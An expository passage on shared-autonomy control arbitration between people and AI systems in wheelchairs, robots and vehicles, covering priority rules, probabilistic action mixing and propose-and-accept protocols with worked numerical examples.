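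The game gives the person priority. While the person is in control, the AI can take over only if the person asks it to. While the AI is in control, the person can always take over if the AI agrees. If it doesn't agree, the person takes over with a probability that represents uncertainty about their intent. This protects people from an AI that takes control unasked, but it also prevents some useful interventions. A wheelchair user who has not seen a post will not ask for help, so the AI is not allowed to steer around it.

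Banik and Hovakimyan proved that the strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can lower the cost by changing its own decisions alone. They applied the theory to a vehicle following a path with straight and curved sections. In practice, the rule needs an accurate estimate of how well the person would drive, which is hard to obtain for someone who has been letting the AI steer.

*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) accounts for attention by modeling the operator's state of mind. That state changes with certain probabilities during the task, so a switching policy can allow for an operator who may not be ready. Designers could estimate the probabilities from data, but estimates for an average operator may not fit a particular person on a given day.

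Song and colleagues chose a more concrete cue for *Assistron*. Pretrained models are often good at reaching for objects but bad at the moment of contact, so the software prompts the person to help just before the robot grasps or releases something. The prompt comes when a detector using the wrist camera detects that contact is near and the model is also about to move the gripper. A message on the screen and feedback through the joystick signal the change. The detector classified 81.2% of test images correctly. The person can also intervene at any time by moving the joystick, which limits the damage when the detector misses a difficult moment.

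### Mixing probabilities instead of actions

Software can also use α as the probability of executing the AI's command instead of the person's, as Cubuktepe and colleagues do for commands that have no meaningful average. This probability can vary with the situation. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) gives the example of a wheelchair user crossing a room where a robotic vacuum cleaner is moving. The user may not see where the vacuum cleaner is going, so the AI should get a high weight wherever a collision is likely. If α is 0.9 in those places, the chair follows the user's command one time in ten. Because the weights are fixed in advance for each situation, a designer with a good model of the user and the room can calculate the probability of a collision before anyone uses the chair.

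Choosing a new action at random in every cycle can still produce the average. Suppose the wheelchair is 3 metres from the post and moves at 1 metre per second. Twenty times a second, the software chooses between the person's +20 and the AI's −20 with equal probability. In each cycle the chair moves 4.7 centimetres forward and 1.7 centimetres to one side. By the time it reaches the post, after about 64 cycles, the steps to the left and right have mostly cancelled, and the chair is typically within 14 centimetres of the centre line. It needs to be 53 centimetres from that line to clear the post, so it almost certainly hits the post, as it would with an equal blend.

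If the software instead draws once and keeps to the result until the chair has passed the post, both outcomes are safe. But half the time, the chair goes left although the user clearly chose right, for no reason the user could understand or predict. The user may find this harder to accept than a consistent rule that sometimes favours the AI.

### Proposing and accepting

One party can also propose an action and leave the other to decide whether the machine executes it. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) divides this process into three stages: one party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the outcome determines what the machine does. The paper distinguishes an AI that gives advice, which the person may carry out or ignore, from one that asks for authorisation and acts only if the person approves.

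The next step depends on how much control each party has and how much attention the person is paying. An attentive person may accept or reject advice to cross a bridge. A person paying little attention may not respond at all, so the machine needs a fallback. Shekhar and colleagues represent these rules separately from the physics of the task, so a designer can change who must approve what without rebuilding the model of how the machine moves, and can still use standard planning software.

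The planner can take the chance of rejection into account. Suppose crossing the bridge would save 10 minutes, but the person accepts that proposal only 30% of the time. Another route would save 6 minutes, and the person accepts it 90% of the time. If a rejected proposal saves nothing, the expected savings are 3 and 5.4 minutes, so the AI should propose the second route. This avoids proposals the person will probably reject, but the person may never hear about the option the AI considers best.

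Javdani and colleagues cite Fern and Tadepalli, who studied assistants whose suggestions a user accepts or rejects. No fast general method is known for finding the best sequence of suggestions. But there is a limit to how much worse than the best a simple strategy of planning only the next suggestion can be.

Accepting a proposal also takes time. If the wheelchair is 3 metres from the post, moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 33 centimetres to stop. The user has less than 2.7 seconds to read the proposal and answer before the chair must start braking. This is long enough to choose a side, but asking about every small steering correction would be impractical. Proposals therefore suit whole manoeuvres, with one party handling the details afterwards.

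The roles can be reversed, as in SAFe-Copilot, where the AI judges the driver's plan. An AI can evaluate plans without getting tired, but it can also reject a good one for reasons the driver never learns.

When a person evaluates the proposals, the arrangement protects them only if they examine each one. Shekhar and colleagues assume that the system can observe the person's level of attention. A button press does not measure attention, because someone who approves every proposal out of habit presses the same button as someone who has checked that the way is clear.
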